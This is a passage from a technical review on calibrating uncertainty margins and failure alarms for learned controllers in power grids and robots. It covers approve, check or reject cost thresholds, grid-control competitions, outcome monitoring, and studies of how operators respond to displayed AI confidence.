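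Suppose a controller changes generator outputs to keep the predicted loading at or below 100% minus a margin *r*. The engineers begin with a margin that they know to be safe, such as 20 points. They run the controller many times, take the largest error of each run and compute a threshold *q* from these. That threshold is valid for the current controller. The next margin *r*′ has to cover *q* plus whatever the policy change adds, so it must satisfy

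*r*′ ≥ *q* + κ|*r*′ − *r*|,

where κ is an upper limit on how many points the errors can grow for each point of change in the margin. If *q* is smaller than *r*, the smallest solution is *r*′ = (*q* + κ*r*)/(1 + κ). If *q* is larger, it is (*q* − κ*r*)/(1 − κ).

In an invented grid where hotter lines are harder to predict, a controller running with margin *r* needs a margin of 11 − 0.1*r*, and the engineers use κ = 0.2. With *r* = 20, they measure *q* = 9. A next margin of 9 would be too narrow, because errors under that controller reach 10.1. The formula instead gives (9 + 0.2 × 20)/1.2 = 10.8, and the controller then needs 9.9. The next update gives 10.1, and the controller needs 10.0. Over the two updates, the margin falls from 20 to 10.1 and is wide enough at every stage.

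In the car test, a simulated pedestrian moved away from the car, but the predictor ignored this reaction. Each update used 1,000 runs, with a coverage target of 90%. The corrected margin shrank and settled at about 0.78, and its coverage stayed on target. When the team used the latest threshold without the correction, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early updates and recovered once the margin had stabilised. A margin calibrated once and then kept was smaller, at about 0.54, and its coverage also fell to nearly zero.

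In a harder test, a simulated drone flew among five others. The corrected margin shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre in five updates, and the drone made better progress towards its goal. But every method, including the uncorrected ones, avoided all collisions, which Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute to the other drones having also learned to avoid collisions. The 2026 test of a safety filter in a maze with 17 obstacles gave a similar result. Against a target of 90%, a margin calibrated once covered the largest error in 66.8% of runs, the latest threshold without correction in 87.2%, and the corrected margin in 99.8%. All three kept every run safe. The correction clearly restores coverage, but these two tests give no evidence that it prevents accidents.

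The 99.8% is far above the 90% target partly because there were only 200 runs. To guard against an unlucky calibration set, the method raises its target by √(ln(1/δ)/(2*n*)), where *n* is the number of runs and δ is the accepted chance of an unlucky set. With 200 runs and δ = 5%, the increase is 8.7 points, so the software aimed for 98.7%. For 95% coverage, the correction uses up the whole 5% allowance unless each update has at least 600 runs. If a run is a day of real operation, each update would take 20 months, so a grid company would have to do the runs in a simulator and accept the simulator's errors.

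The chances of an unlucky set also add up over a series of updates. The joint guarantee is one minus the sum of the δ values, so it falls to zero after 20 updates at 5% each. Anyone planning many updates should choose a much smaller δ from the start.

κ is the weakest point of the guarantee. The papers derive it from limits on how sharply the system and the controller respond to small changes, and it grows exponentially with the length of the run. Engineers can estimate κ from data instead, but this makes the guarantee less certain. The formula requires κ to be below 1, and the proof that the margin converges requires it to be below one third. The drone test used 0.6, so the proof does not cover the convergence observed there.

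The method also assumes that a small change in the margin causes a small change in the action, which is reasonable for generator outputs but not for the switching proposal. Moving the margin by a tenth of a point can make a controller choose a switch at a different substation, and no modest κ would cover that jump.

### Alarms during a robot's run

Robot engineers have taken the less ambitious approach of leaving the controller unchanged and adding an alarm that stops a run when it appears to be failing.

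*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful runs because a robot can fail in too many ways to collect examples of them all. A network scores how unusual each moment of a run is. In the version that worked best, the network learns to turn the robot's observations into random noise with a known distribution. Familiar observations become typical noise and unfamiliar ones become extreme values, so the size of the result serves as the score.

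The engineers then record the scores on a new set of successful runs and use a form of conformal prediction for whole curves to calculate a threshold that varies over the course of the task. Because the threshold varies, a single difficult hour doesn't set the width for the whole day. If the tolerated false-alarm rate is 5%, a new successful run has at least a 95% chance of staying below the threshold from start to finish.

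Xu and colleagues tested several scores on four simulated tasks, with and without a sudden shift of the camera, and on two real tasks, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. With the best score for each setting, balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without an alarm, averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. If the false-alarm rate really were 5%, a balanced accuracy of 76% would mean catching 57% of failures. These averages are also optimistic because the best score was picked afterwards, whereas an engineer would have to choose one in advance.

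The alarms usually came before a successful run would have ended, often at a visible event such as a part slipping from the gripper. Each score took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds to compute, compared with 1.45 seconds for an earlier method that sampled 256 possible actions at every step.

The false-alarm limit did not hold when conditions changed on the real robot. With a crumpled towel or a towel of a new colour, some alarms went off in almost every successful run. The successful runs in these conditions were often slow or jerky, and Xu and colleagues suggest that some should perhaps count as failures. Calibrating on successful runs from the new conditions helped, but someone has to know about the change and collect those runs first.

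*SAFE* (2025) detects failures in robots controlled by vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. These robots regularly face tasks they were not trained on, so an alarm that treated everything new as a failure would raise too many false alarms to be useful. SAFE uses the model's internal values from just before it produces an action. The paper reports that these values move into the same region when the robot is failing, whatever the task. A small network, trained on both successful and failed runs, turns the values into a failure score, and SAFE uses successful runs to set the score's alarm threshold.

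The paper measures the chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful one, which would be 50% for guessing. On unseen simulated tasks, the two versions of SAFE averaged 77% and 78%, against 74% for the best alternative. On one of the four combinations of model and benchmark, an older method that compares successive action plans did slightly better than SAFE, at 85.3% against 84.5%. The threshold is set using seen tasks, so its limit on false alarms does not formally extend to unseen ones.

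### When the alarm's calibration is out of date

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, examined how SAFE performs when the robot's surroundings differ from those in the calibration runs. They added runs with distracting objects, cluttered backgrounds or reworded instructions to train the alarm and set its threshold, then tested it under other changes, including new objects and tasks.

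The table gives F1 scores averaged over false-alarm settings from 10% to 90%. An F1 score is high only when most alarms are correct and most failures are caught. The first row is for an alarm that goes off in every run. π₀ and π₀-FAST are two versions of one robot model.

| Alarm | π₀, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π₀, real robot | π₀-FAST, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
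| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

The added runs helped in every column, but on the real robot with π₀, both alarms did worse than one that is always on. An always-on alarm is hard to beat when most runs fail, but the comparison still shows how little the two alarms added there. At a false-alarm setting of 5%, which is closer to what an operator would choose, SAFE's F1 score on that robot was 0.15 and SAFECAST's was 0.24.

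The number of calibration runs may be part of the reason. For π₀ on the real robot, Rajaprakash and colleagues had 14 successful calibration runs under the original conditions and nine under altered ones. Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of 5% takes at least 19 runs. The alarm generally performed worse when they used a wider variety of altered conditions than when they used only distracting objects and reworded instructions. They say the method improves the threshold in practice but does not restore the formal guarantee, and may still fail under changes unlike the ones they added.

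The cheapest option, an alarm trained in simulation and calibrated on real altered runs, was also one of the more promising. It scored 0.52, against 0.48 for an alarm trained and calibrated only on the small set of real runs. A grid company is in a similar position because it has a good simulator and few real failures.

### Few false alarms, many missed failures

The thresholds for all three alarms come from successful runs, so even perfect calibration limits only how often a successful run sets off the alarm, not how many failures go unnoticed. A score made of random numbers, calibrated in the same way, would also set off the alarm in 5% of successful runs, but it would miss 95% of failures.

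Suppose a robot makes 1,000 runs and 100 fail. Each hypothetical alarm in the table has a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%, so it goes off needlessly in 45 of the 900 successful runs.

| Share of failures caught | Failures missed | Share of alarms that are right | Share of silent runs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (random score) | 95 | 10% | 10% |
| 57% | 43 | 56% | 4.8% |
| 95% | 5 | 68% | 0.6% |

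With the random score, a silent run fails as often as any other run, so silence does not help predict failure. An operator who knows only the 5% limit cannot tell which row applies, because the limit is the same in all three.

Most alarms can be false even when the limit on false alarms holds. If only 10 of the 1,000 runs fail and the alarm catches 57% of failures, there are about 50 false alarms and 6 true ones, so about one alarm in ten is right. *SAFE* describes an alarm as declaring a failure "with nominal confidence 1 − α", which could be misread as meaning that 95% of alarms are right.

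To limit missed failures, engineers need failed runs. They can reverse the calibration by collecting 19 failed runs and setting the threshold at the lowest of their peak scores. A new failure of the same kind then sets off the alarm with at least 95% probability, but the false-alarm rate is no longer controlled and depends on how well the score separates failed runs from successful ones. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a separation of 78%, like SAFE's on unseen tasks, means an alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate catches about 29% of failures. An alarm that catches 95% of failures would also go off in about 71% of successful runs.

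On a grid, most of the failed runs would have to come from a simulator, since real overloads after a switch are rare. The 95% guarantee would then cover only the kinds of failure the engineers simulated, in the simulated proportions.

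## Setting the rule for approving, checking or rejecting

An operator can use a calibrated margin to work out how likely a proposal is to overload a line. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on what an overload costs compared with a check and with the fallback. Once a company has put numbers on these three costs, it can calculate the thresholds for approving, checking or rejecting a proposal.

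### From costs to thresholds

In 1970, C. K. Chow analysed pattern-recognition systems that can decline to answer, an ability now called the reject option. His standard result is that if the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and *d* for declining, the system should answer only when its probability of being wrong is below *d*. An operator has a third option, checking, which adds a second threshold.

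Suppose an overload costs 100, the fallback costs 2 and a check costs 0.5, in any unit of money. Let *p* be the probability that the proposed switch overloads a line. If the check is reliable, the operator pays for the fallback only when the check finds an overload.

| Choice | Average cost | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 3% | *p* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 100*p* | 0.10 | 3.00 | 90.00 |
| Check | 0.5 + 2*p* | 0.50 | 0.56 | 2.30 |
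| Reject | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Approving has the lowest expected loss when 100*p* is below 0.5 + 2*p*, which means *p* is below 0.5/98, or about 0.5%. Checking has the lowest expected loss from there up to 75%, where 0.5 + 2*p* reaches 2, the loss from using the fallback. Above 75%, the check would usually end in the fallback, so the operator should go straight to it. If no check is possible, the operator should approve when *p* is below 2/100 = 2% and reject when it is above, which is Chow's rule.

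The approval threshold depends strongly on the cost of an overload, which is the hardest of the three costs to estimate. If an overload costs 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold falls to 0.05%. The upper threshold stays at 75% because it depends only on the costs of the check and the fallback.

The upper threshold depends heavily on how good the check is. If the simulator misses one overload in twenty, checking costs 0.5 + 6.9*p* on average. The approval threshold hardly moves, but the upper one falls from 75% to 22%. A check also doesn't help with noise. If the 3% risk comes entirely from passing clouds, checking adds 0.5 to the cost and leaves the risk at 3%, so rejecting immediately would cost less.

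### Why a 95% range is too weak

Approving can be the worst choice even when the 95% range lies inside the limit. Suppose the top of the range just touches the limit and the misses split evenly between high and low. The chance of an overload is then 2.5%, so approving has an average loss of 2.5, compared with 2 for rejecting and 0.55 for checking.

To approve without a check, the operator needs a one-sided bound that the loading exceeds at most 0.5% of the time. A finite bound at that level requires at least 199 held-out cases, so a company with 99 could never approve a proposal on the margin alone. Suppose the grid company collects 199 cases and the largest signed score, which sets the bound, is 3.3. The bound for the switching proposal is then 88 + 3.3 × 3.95 = 101%. This is above the limit, so the proposal should go to the simulator, even though the earlier 95% range, 77.7% to 98.3%, was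 within the limit.

Even 199 cases are only the minimum, because the bound then depends on the single worst case. About 13.5% of companies that calibrate with 199 cases would have a true miss rate above 1%, which is twice the target. If the operator approves only half of all proposals, up to 1% of the approved ones could exceed their bounds.

### Three signals and a table

The width of the range alone is a poor basis for a decision because it doesn't show how close the prediction is to the limit. Suppose one proposal has a predicted loading of 60% ± 15 and another 97% ± 3, both with 95% ranges. A rule that sends proposals with wide ranges for checking would flag the first, which has practically no chance of an overload, and approve the second, which has a 2.5% chance. Width is more useful as a sign of unfamiliar conditions, as in the tokamak study. Even then, it doesn't reveal errors that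 all the ensemble's members share, such as those in extreme heat.

A better rule combines three signals:

| Is the 99.5% upper bound below the limit? | Is the input familiar? | Is an independent check available in time? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes or no | Approve |
| Yes | No | Yes | Check |
| Yes | No | No | Reject |
| No | Yes | Yes | Check, or reject if an overload is more than 75% likely |
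| No | Yes | No | Approve if the 98% upper bound is below the limit, otherwise reject |
| No | No | Yes | Check |
| No | No | No | Reject |

The rule accepts a 2% risk in the fifth row but requires a check at 0.5% in the fourth. No check is available in the fifth row, and the only alternative to accepting the risk is a fallback with a loss of 2. The 98% bound needs at least 49 held-out cases.

The rows for unfamiliar inputs do not use the probabilities, because the company calibrated them under other conditions. In the invented tests that left out a regime, the 95% ranges missed the true value between 12% and 33% of the time, so a bound below the limit cannot support a claim of 2% risk. The familiarity signal should come from a monitor that the company has tested on regimes left out of training, plus a written list of conditions, such as temperatures above 30 °C, that count as unfamiliar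 whatever the monitor shows.

The check must also not share the network's errors. If the network learned from a simulator that still models the old transformer, running the same simulator will confirm the wrong answer.

### Safety layers and unsafe fallbacks

Engineers often build part of such a rule into the software. van der Sar and colleagues review three kinds of rule that developers add to learned grid controllers: a threshold below which the controller does nothing, rules for disconnecting and reconnecting lines, and rules for returning the grid to its standard layout.

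A stricter layer simulates every action before it happens and blocks those that would overload a line. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested one that simulates a single step ahead and replaces the action with doing nothing if any line would exceed 98% of its limit. On a small test grid with a forced line outage, an ordinary reinforcement-learning controller lasted 50 of 200 steps on average, and its peak loading averaged 121%. With the layer, which blocked about 24 actions per run, the controller lasted 158 steps, but its peak loading still averaged 114%.

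These figures contradict Malik's claim that the layer enforces safety regardless of the controller's quality. The likely reason is that the outage had already overloaded the grid, so blocking an action left the overload in place. A two-level controller with the same kind of layer lasted all 200 steps with an average peak of 85%, and the layer almost never intervened. These results deserve caution because they come from 20 runs in a single-author preprint that still contains drafting notes.

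Better evidence that doing nothing can be dangerous comes from TenneT. In *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) studied one heavily congested day on part of the Dutch grid. For each hour, they calculated the highest loading on any line if any single grid element failed, a standard security test. With the standard layout, in which all the connections between busbars inside substations are closed, that loading was above 100% in 23 of the 24 hours and reached 144% in the worst one. Only plans that stayed out of the standard layout all day kept it below 100%. An operator who rejected every proposal and kept the standard layout would therefore have had an insecure grid nearly all day.

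If the fallback itself has a probability *q* of ending in an overload, rejecting costs 2 + 100*q* instead of 2. With *q* = 5%, rejecting costs 7, so without a check the operator should approve any proposal with a risk below 7% instead of 2%. The display should therefore show the fallback's margin next to the proposal's. Redispatching usually has a smaller *q* than doing nothing, but it costs more.

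### Few bad proposals, many false flags

Suppose 1% of proposals would overload a line, and a flag goes off for 90% of these and 10% of the rest. Among 10,000 proposals, 100 would overload a line and 9,900 would not. The flag goes off for 90 of the first group and 990 of the second, so 8.3% of flagged proposals (90 of 1,080) would overload a line.

Under the cost rule, a flag can be valuable even if it is wrong eleven times out of twelve. A flagged proposal has an 8.3% risk, well inside the range where checking costs least. An unflagged one has a risk of 10/8,920, or 0.11%, which is low enough to approve. Checking only the flagged proposals costs 1,720 in total, against 10,000 for approving everything and 5,200 for checking everything. Sending every flagged proposal straight to the fallback costs 3,160, so the flag is a bad reason to reject a proposal.

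A flag becomes less useful as bad proposals become rarer. If one proposal in 2,000 is bad, a flagged proposal has only a 0.45% chance of being bad, so the operator should approve it like the others. A flag that was useful on a poor controller can therefore become useless on a better one, even if its error rates stay the same.

Most uncertainty signals are scores, so someone has to choose the score above which a proposal is flagged. Engineers can choose this threshold from a curve that plots error against the share of proposals referred to the operator. To draw the curve, they sort held-out proposals from most to least uncertain, refer the top of the list for checking, and measure how many bad proposals remain among the rest. The table gives an invented curve for the same 10,000 proposals.

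| Share referred | Bad proposals caught, of 100 | Share of the rest that are bad | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.00% | 10,000 |
| 2% | 50 | 0.51% | 5,200 |
| 5% | 75 | 0.26% | 2,900 |
| 10.8% | 90 | 0.11% | 1,720 |
| 20% | 95 | 0.06% | 1,690 |
| 30% | 97 | 0.04% | 1,994 |
| 100% | 100 | – | 5,200 |

If the uncertainty signal were useless, 1% of the unchecked proposals would be bad however many the operator checked. With a perfect signal, none would be bad once the operator had checked the first 1%.

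Referring 2% of proposals brings the average risk of the rest down to the approval threshold, but it costs three times as much as referring 20% because the riskiest of the approved proposals are still well above the threshold. The company should keep referring proposals, riskiest first, until the next one on the list has a risk of about 0.5%. Raising the share referred from 10.8% to 20% adds 920 checks and catches five bad proposals, a rate of 0.54%, so the extra checks are just worth making. The next 1,000 checks catch only two bad proposals, which is too few to justify them.

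At 288 proposals a day, referring 20% means 58 checks. Few control rooms have enough staff for that. If operators can manage only 14 checks a day, about 5% of proposals, the cost rises to 2,900, and the company can compare the increase with the cost of another engineer.

### Attention as a budget: the 2021 grid competition

RTE has run a series of competitions called "Learning to run a power network", in which software controllers operate a simulated grid. The 2021 edition, which attracted 100 participants, also tested whether the controllers could warn an operator before failing. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes its rules and results.

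Each controller ran 24 one-week scenarios in five-minute steps, while a simulated opponent disconnected a line about once a day for two to eight hours. A scenario ended in failure if any customers lost power. The controller could raise an alarm naming one of three regions of the grid. To model limited human attention, each alarm used one unit of a budget that held at most three units and refilled at 1.5 units a day. A controller with less than one unit left could not raise an alarm.

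An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure, because a later one would leave an operator no time to study the problem and an earlier one would be too vague to be useful. The score for a warned failure peaked at 100 for an alarm 35 minutes ahead and fell towards zero at the ends of the window. Naming the wrong region took a third off the score. A failure without a valid alarm scored −200 and a week without failure scored 100, so a controller could not gain by failing on purpose. The alarms made up 30% of the total score and the cost of running the grid 70%.

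The two best controllers each survived 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner raised a valid alarm before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four of eight. Most of the missed failures came soon after the opponent disconnected a high-voltage line, when the alarm went off too late. In one scenario, the runner-up raised its last alarm 75 minutes before the failure and then ran out of alarm budget. Even valid alarms were imprecise, and the winner timed one perfectly but named the wrong region.

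The winner raised 0.63 alarms a day, or about 80 over roughly 132 days, so only about 6% were valid warnings of a failure. That is close to the 8.3% in the base-rate example, though many of the other alarms probably marked real trouble that the controller then resolved. The runner-up raised 0.78 alarms a day and lacked the budget for another alarm 10% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the winner.

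The winner probably did better because it planned ahead. It used a neural network to predict how actions would change the line loadings, searched for sequences of up to four actions and simulated the best ones. It raised an alarm only if no sequence relieved the overload. The runner-up looked for the best immediate action. It relied mainly on rules for its alarms, along with a learned model that estimated how appropriate an alarm would be. Neither accounted for uncertainty about the next few steps.

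Marot and colleagues also tried simple alarm rules on two other controllers, one that did nothing and one that simulated many actions before choosing. The simplest rule raised an alarm when one line was out and another was overloaded. It gave a successful alarm in 14 of 24 month-long scenarios for the controller that did nothing, but in only 10 for the one that simulated actions. Adding a simulation of what would happen if each vulnerable line failed raised the counts to 21 and 13. The more capable controller solved many of the problems that set off the rules, which wasted the alarm budget, and the causes of its failures were harder to spot. An alarm tuned on a weak controller may do worse on a stronger one, so a company should retest the alarm after every upgrade.

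### What later editions changed

The 2022 edition, described in *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), updated the simulator and its data to represent zero-carbon power systems, which are harder to control. The 2023 edition brought back warnings, but a controller now had to raise an alert in advance for any line whose loss it might not be able to handle, rather than predict its own failure.

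This is easier to score, because each outage tests whether an alert was right. The default reward in RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* looks at the hour after each outage:

| | Controller fails within the hour | Controller survives the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Alert before the outage | +2 | −1 |
| No alert | −10 | +1 |

These rewards imply a threshold, just as the costs of checking and rejecting do. If the probability of failure after an outage is *q*, an alert earns 2*q* − (1 − *q*) on average and silence earns −10*q* + (1 − *q*). The alert is better when *q* is above 2/14, or about 14%. A control room that considers a missed failure more serious could raise the penalty of 10, which would lower the threshold.

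RTE's scoring code (2023) weighted operation at 60%, alerts at 25% and the use of renewable energy at 15%. Artelys' controller won because of its alert score. According to *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), the company's own account of its win, the controller scored slightly below the runner-up on operation (61.5 against 61.9) and well below it on renewables (85 against 98), but scored 61 against 49 on alerts and finished 0.85 points ahead overall.

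Artelys' controller used several layers of rules. It acted only when needed, for example when a line's current or forecast loading passed a threshold. It tried switching before redispatching, and simulated each action before carrying it out. When the grid was calm, it moved back towards the original layout. In a separate test on a more realistic simulator, its score on operation and renewables fell from 66.2 to 61.7, then rose to 63.3 after retraining. A real grid would differ from both simulators in ways that nobody has measured.

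### Checking everything: TenneT's GridOptions

GridOptions checks every proposal, so it needs no rule for choosing which ones to check. It can do this because operators at TenneT use it the evening before, when an hour of computing time is acceptable. The first version covers part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations.

According to Viebahn and colleagues, the tool first keeps only grid layouts that stay within limits for many hours in a row. It then searches for good daily sequences of these layouts under many different weightings of the goals, which include low line loadings, few switching times and few open connections inside substations. Finally, it groups the results by the substations involved and takes the best few from each group, so that the operator sees plans that differ. Simple plans often cut the loading of congested lines by 10–20%.

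The tool could produce new plans every day, but the first deployment used a fixed shortlist that the team updated about once a month. Computing new plans daily took too long, and operators had to understand each unfamiliar plan thoroughly before using it. The familiarity signal in the decision table should perhaps reflect how familiar a plan is to the operators as well as to the network, since plans that no operator understands take longer to check.

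Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions as giving evidence for and against a range of options, instead of recommending one to accept or reject. They list uncertainty estimates among the improvements it still needs. This approach avoids an approval threshold, but operators still need a margin because the plans rely on forecasts. A plan whose simulated loading peaks at 98% could overload a line if the wind forecast is slightly off.

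A search can also miss good options, which matters when an operator rejects switching altogether and pays for redispatching. For the congested day they studied, Groeneveld and colleagues found all 83 of the best trade-offs between loading, switching and complexity. The best version of an evolutionary search, a common trial-and-error method, found only nine of these after 30 minutes, and none of its plans kept the loading below 100%. Their exact method found such plans, including one with a single switch, in under three minutes once the loadings of all the layouts were available. It used the linear approximation of power flow, and they warn that a result below 100% does not guarantee safe voltages or stability, so an operator would still need to run the full simulation before approving a plan.

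### Logging outcomes and withdrawing the margin

Every threshold in the decision table depends on the margin still being calibrated. To test this, the company must record each proposal with its inputs, the version of the network, the predicted range, the familiarity signal, the result of any check, the operator's decision and the loading that followed. Few companies seem ready to do this. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not trace afterwards which information an AI system had used or how it had acted on it. Leyli-abadi and colleagues, who include staff of RTE and TenneT, want any such system to be traceable and auditable. They follow the European Union's AI Act and call a full risk assessment the first step for GridOptions.

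The simplest monitor counts misses. With valid 95% ranges, 100 outcomes contain five misses on average, and 11 or more occur only about 1% of the time. But a count over 100 outcomes reacts slowly. A cumulative sum test, a standard tool in industrial quality control, reacts faster to large failures. To detect a miss rate that has risen from 5% to 15%, the software keeps a running score:

1. Start at 1.
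2. After each miss, multiply the score by 0.15/0.05 = 3. After each hit, multiply it by 0.85/0.95 = 0.895.
3. If the score falls below 1, reset it to 1.
4. If it reaches 1,000, withdraw the margin.

If the ranges are valid and the misses are independent, false alarms are at least 1,000 outcomes apart on average. The score reaches 1,000 after about 100 outcomes if the true miss rate is 15%, and after about 15 if it is 50%. Seven misses in a row always bring it to at least 1,000. Each operating regime needs its own score, because calm hours would otherwise offset the misses in storms.

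The 99.5% bound is much harder to monitor. Even if it failed four times as often as it should, there would be a 36% chance of seeing no failures in 50 switches. The company should therefore watch the 95% range as an early warning, and stop trusting the bound if the range misses more often than it should. Good coverage at 95% is weaker evidence that the bound holds, since rare large errors may be more common than in the calibration data.

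The company has no measured loading to log for rejected proposals. It can run them through the simulator later and keep a separate count, but this tests the network only against the simulator, not against the grid.

Withdrawing the margin means that the display stops showing it and every proposal goes to a check or to the fallback. In the example of 10,000 proposals, the total cost was 1,690 with a working signal at its best setting and 5,200 with every proposal checked, so withdrawing a working margin adds about 0.35 per proposal. If the signal has become useless but the operator still relies on it to refer 20% of proposals, the total cost is 9,040, or 0.38 per proposal more than checking everything. Because these two mistakes cost about the same, the company should withdraw the margin once failure seems about as likely as not.

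The company should also decide in advance the conditions for restoring the margin. Recalibrating the approval bound takes at least 199 new outcomes, so if operators carry out five proposed switches a day, they will have to check every proposal for at least 40 days.

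## How operators respond to displayed confidence

An operator who reads a calibrated margin can still accept wrong advice (over-reliance, or misuse), for example by approving a switch that overloads a line. The operator can also reject correct advice (under-reliance, or disuse), for example by paying for redispatching when the switch would have worked. A display can reduce one of these errors and increase the other.

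With the costs used earlier, 100 for an overload and 2 for the fallback, approving a bad switch costs 98 more than rejecting it, and rejecting a good one costs 2 more than approving it. One bad approval therefore costs as much as 49 needless rejections. Experiments on displayed confidence often report overall accuracy, which counts both errors equally, so a control room should look at the two error rates separately.

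### Pilots with an icing aid

Some of the best evidence comes from aviation. Ice on an aircraft's wings or tail can make it stall, and pilots often have to work out what is wrong from a few ambiguous cues. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) describe a neural network that estimates the severity of icing from sensor data, and a simulator study of how to present such information. They randomly assigned 27 commercial pilots to fly with no aid, with a status display that showed where the ice was, or with a command display that recommended a response. Each pilot flew 20 approaches, 16 of them with ice, and the displays' information was right 70% of the time.

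Pilots without an aid stalled on 30% of approaches. Those with an aid stalled on 18% when its information was right and 89% when it was wrong. These figures combine the two displays. If the aid was right on 70% of approaches, pilots with an aid stalled on about 39% overall. It would have had to be right about 83% of the time to match the 30% stall rate of pilots without one. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites an older estimate that aids may start to do harm when they are right less than 70–75% of the time, but the threshold depends on how much damage wrong advice does.

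When the information was wrong, pilots made fewer errors with the status display than with the command display. Bragg and colleagues conclude that a command display may still be better when a pilot has to act at once, as in a stall, and a status display when there is more time or a wrong action would have severe consequences. A switching proposal is a command, so an operator with half an hour to decide would probably do better if the display also showed the line loadings before and after the switch.

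*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), a later study from the same project, tested displayed confidence with two groups of 15 instructor pilots. Each pilot flew 28 simulated approaches with a neural-network icing aid. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other saw its confidence, updated continually. Pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, though pilots can do this only when there is time for a second try.

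### Why confidence helped pilots but not students

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) found no such benefit. In the study, 131 students chose the better of two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per mission. An automated aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and learned in training that these words meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right. These rates were accurate, and each label applied to half the missions.

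The students did use the labels, and the lower-confidence label made them more sceptical of both right and wrong advice. When the label was "highly confident", they accepted 91% of right advice and rejected 64% of wrong advice. When it was "somewhat confident", they accepted 87% and rejected 74%. The table converts these rates into results per 1,000 missions.

| Group and label | Missions | Correct if the student always accepted | Correct decisions made |
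|---|---|---|---|
| Saw labels: highly confident | 500 | 450 | 442 |
| Saw labels: somewhat confident | 500 | 300 | 409 |
| Saw labels: total | 1,000 | 750 | 851 |
| Saw no labels | 1,000 | 750 | 843 |

The difference between 851 and 843 is well within chance. There was also little to gain, because the students had chosen correctly on 82–84% of practice missions without any aid. Even if they had accepted every highly confident recommendation and judged the rest as they did, they would have made only about 859 correct decisions.

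Tatasciore and colleagues point out that the pilots' aid was right 89% of the time at high confidence but only 25% at low confidence. With two options to choose from, a user who always did the opposite of its low-confidence advice would be right 75% of the time. A user who did this with the students' aid would be right only 40% of the time, because that aid's low-confidence advice was right 60% of the time. Some of the pilots did report rejecting all low-confidence advice, including the quarter that was right. Displayed confidence helps most when it changes which action is best, and a label that means 60% accuracy seldom does.

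People may also depend more on a confidence signal when they have less time to check advice, though nobody has yet tested this in the vehicle task. Tatasciore and colleagues cite experiments in which participants had a second task to do at the same time, and alarms with three levels ("ok", "potentially too high" and "too high") worked better than alarms with two. A busy control room resembles those experiments more than it resembles a student working on one mission at a time.

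The value of a low-confidence mark also depends on what operators do with the proposals they doubt. Suppose the mark changed grid operators' behaviour as much as it changed the students', so that the operators turned away 10 more of every 100 bad proposals and 4 more of every 100 good ones. Among 10,000 proposals, 100 of them bad, that would stop 10 overloads and turn away 396 good switches. Sending all of these to the fallback would save the company 980 on the overloads and lose it 792 on the good switches. Sending them to a simulator check at 0.5 each would save 975 and lose 198. The mark should therefore prompt a check, and the display should offer one directly.

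### Explaining the advice

Tatasciore and colleagues also varied how much the display explained. In half the missions, the students saw how the aid had scored each vehicle and which factors it had considered. With this explanation they decided faster and accepted about 91% of correct advice, compared with 86% without it. They rejected about 73% of wrong advice either way. So the explanation reduced under-reliance but not over-reliance, which is the more serious error in a control room.

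Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, had students steer a simulated ship to avoid collisions while an aid recommended turning left or right. In one experiment with 56 students, half saw a confidence score beside each recommendation. The score made no significant difference to how often students followed the aid, how safely they steered or how much they trusted it.

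The scores ranked the problems correctly but varied much less than the aid's accuracy. On the easiest problems, the aid was always right and displayed a confidence of 75–80%. On the hardest, it was right 59% of the time and displayed 65–69%. This range was so narrow that a student could hardly learn from it which advice to follow. The students also followed the aid less on hard problems (64% of the time, against 81% on easy ones, averaged over both groups), so they may have sensed the difficulty without the score.

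In the other experiment, 72 students learned beforehand that the aid took the rules of navigation into account. Those rules normally favour turning right. When the aid correctly advised turning left, the students complied 61% of the time, against 48% in an earlier study. They also followed wrong advice less often, 68% of the time against 85%. Both kinds of error fell, which is rare in this literature. But these were separate studies, and the researchers had also changed the aid to include the rules, so the explanation may not account for all of the improvement.

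### When the displayed confidence is wrong

All the labels so far were at least roughly accurate. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the effect of inaccurate ones. In an online experiment, 126 people guessed whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

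Fewer than three in ten participants who used a miscalibrated AI noticed the problem, and most thought its confidence was about right. Participants improved their accuracy over their first answers by 11.9 percentage points with the calibrated AI, 7.2 with the overconfident AI and 6.5 with the underconfident one.

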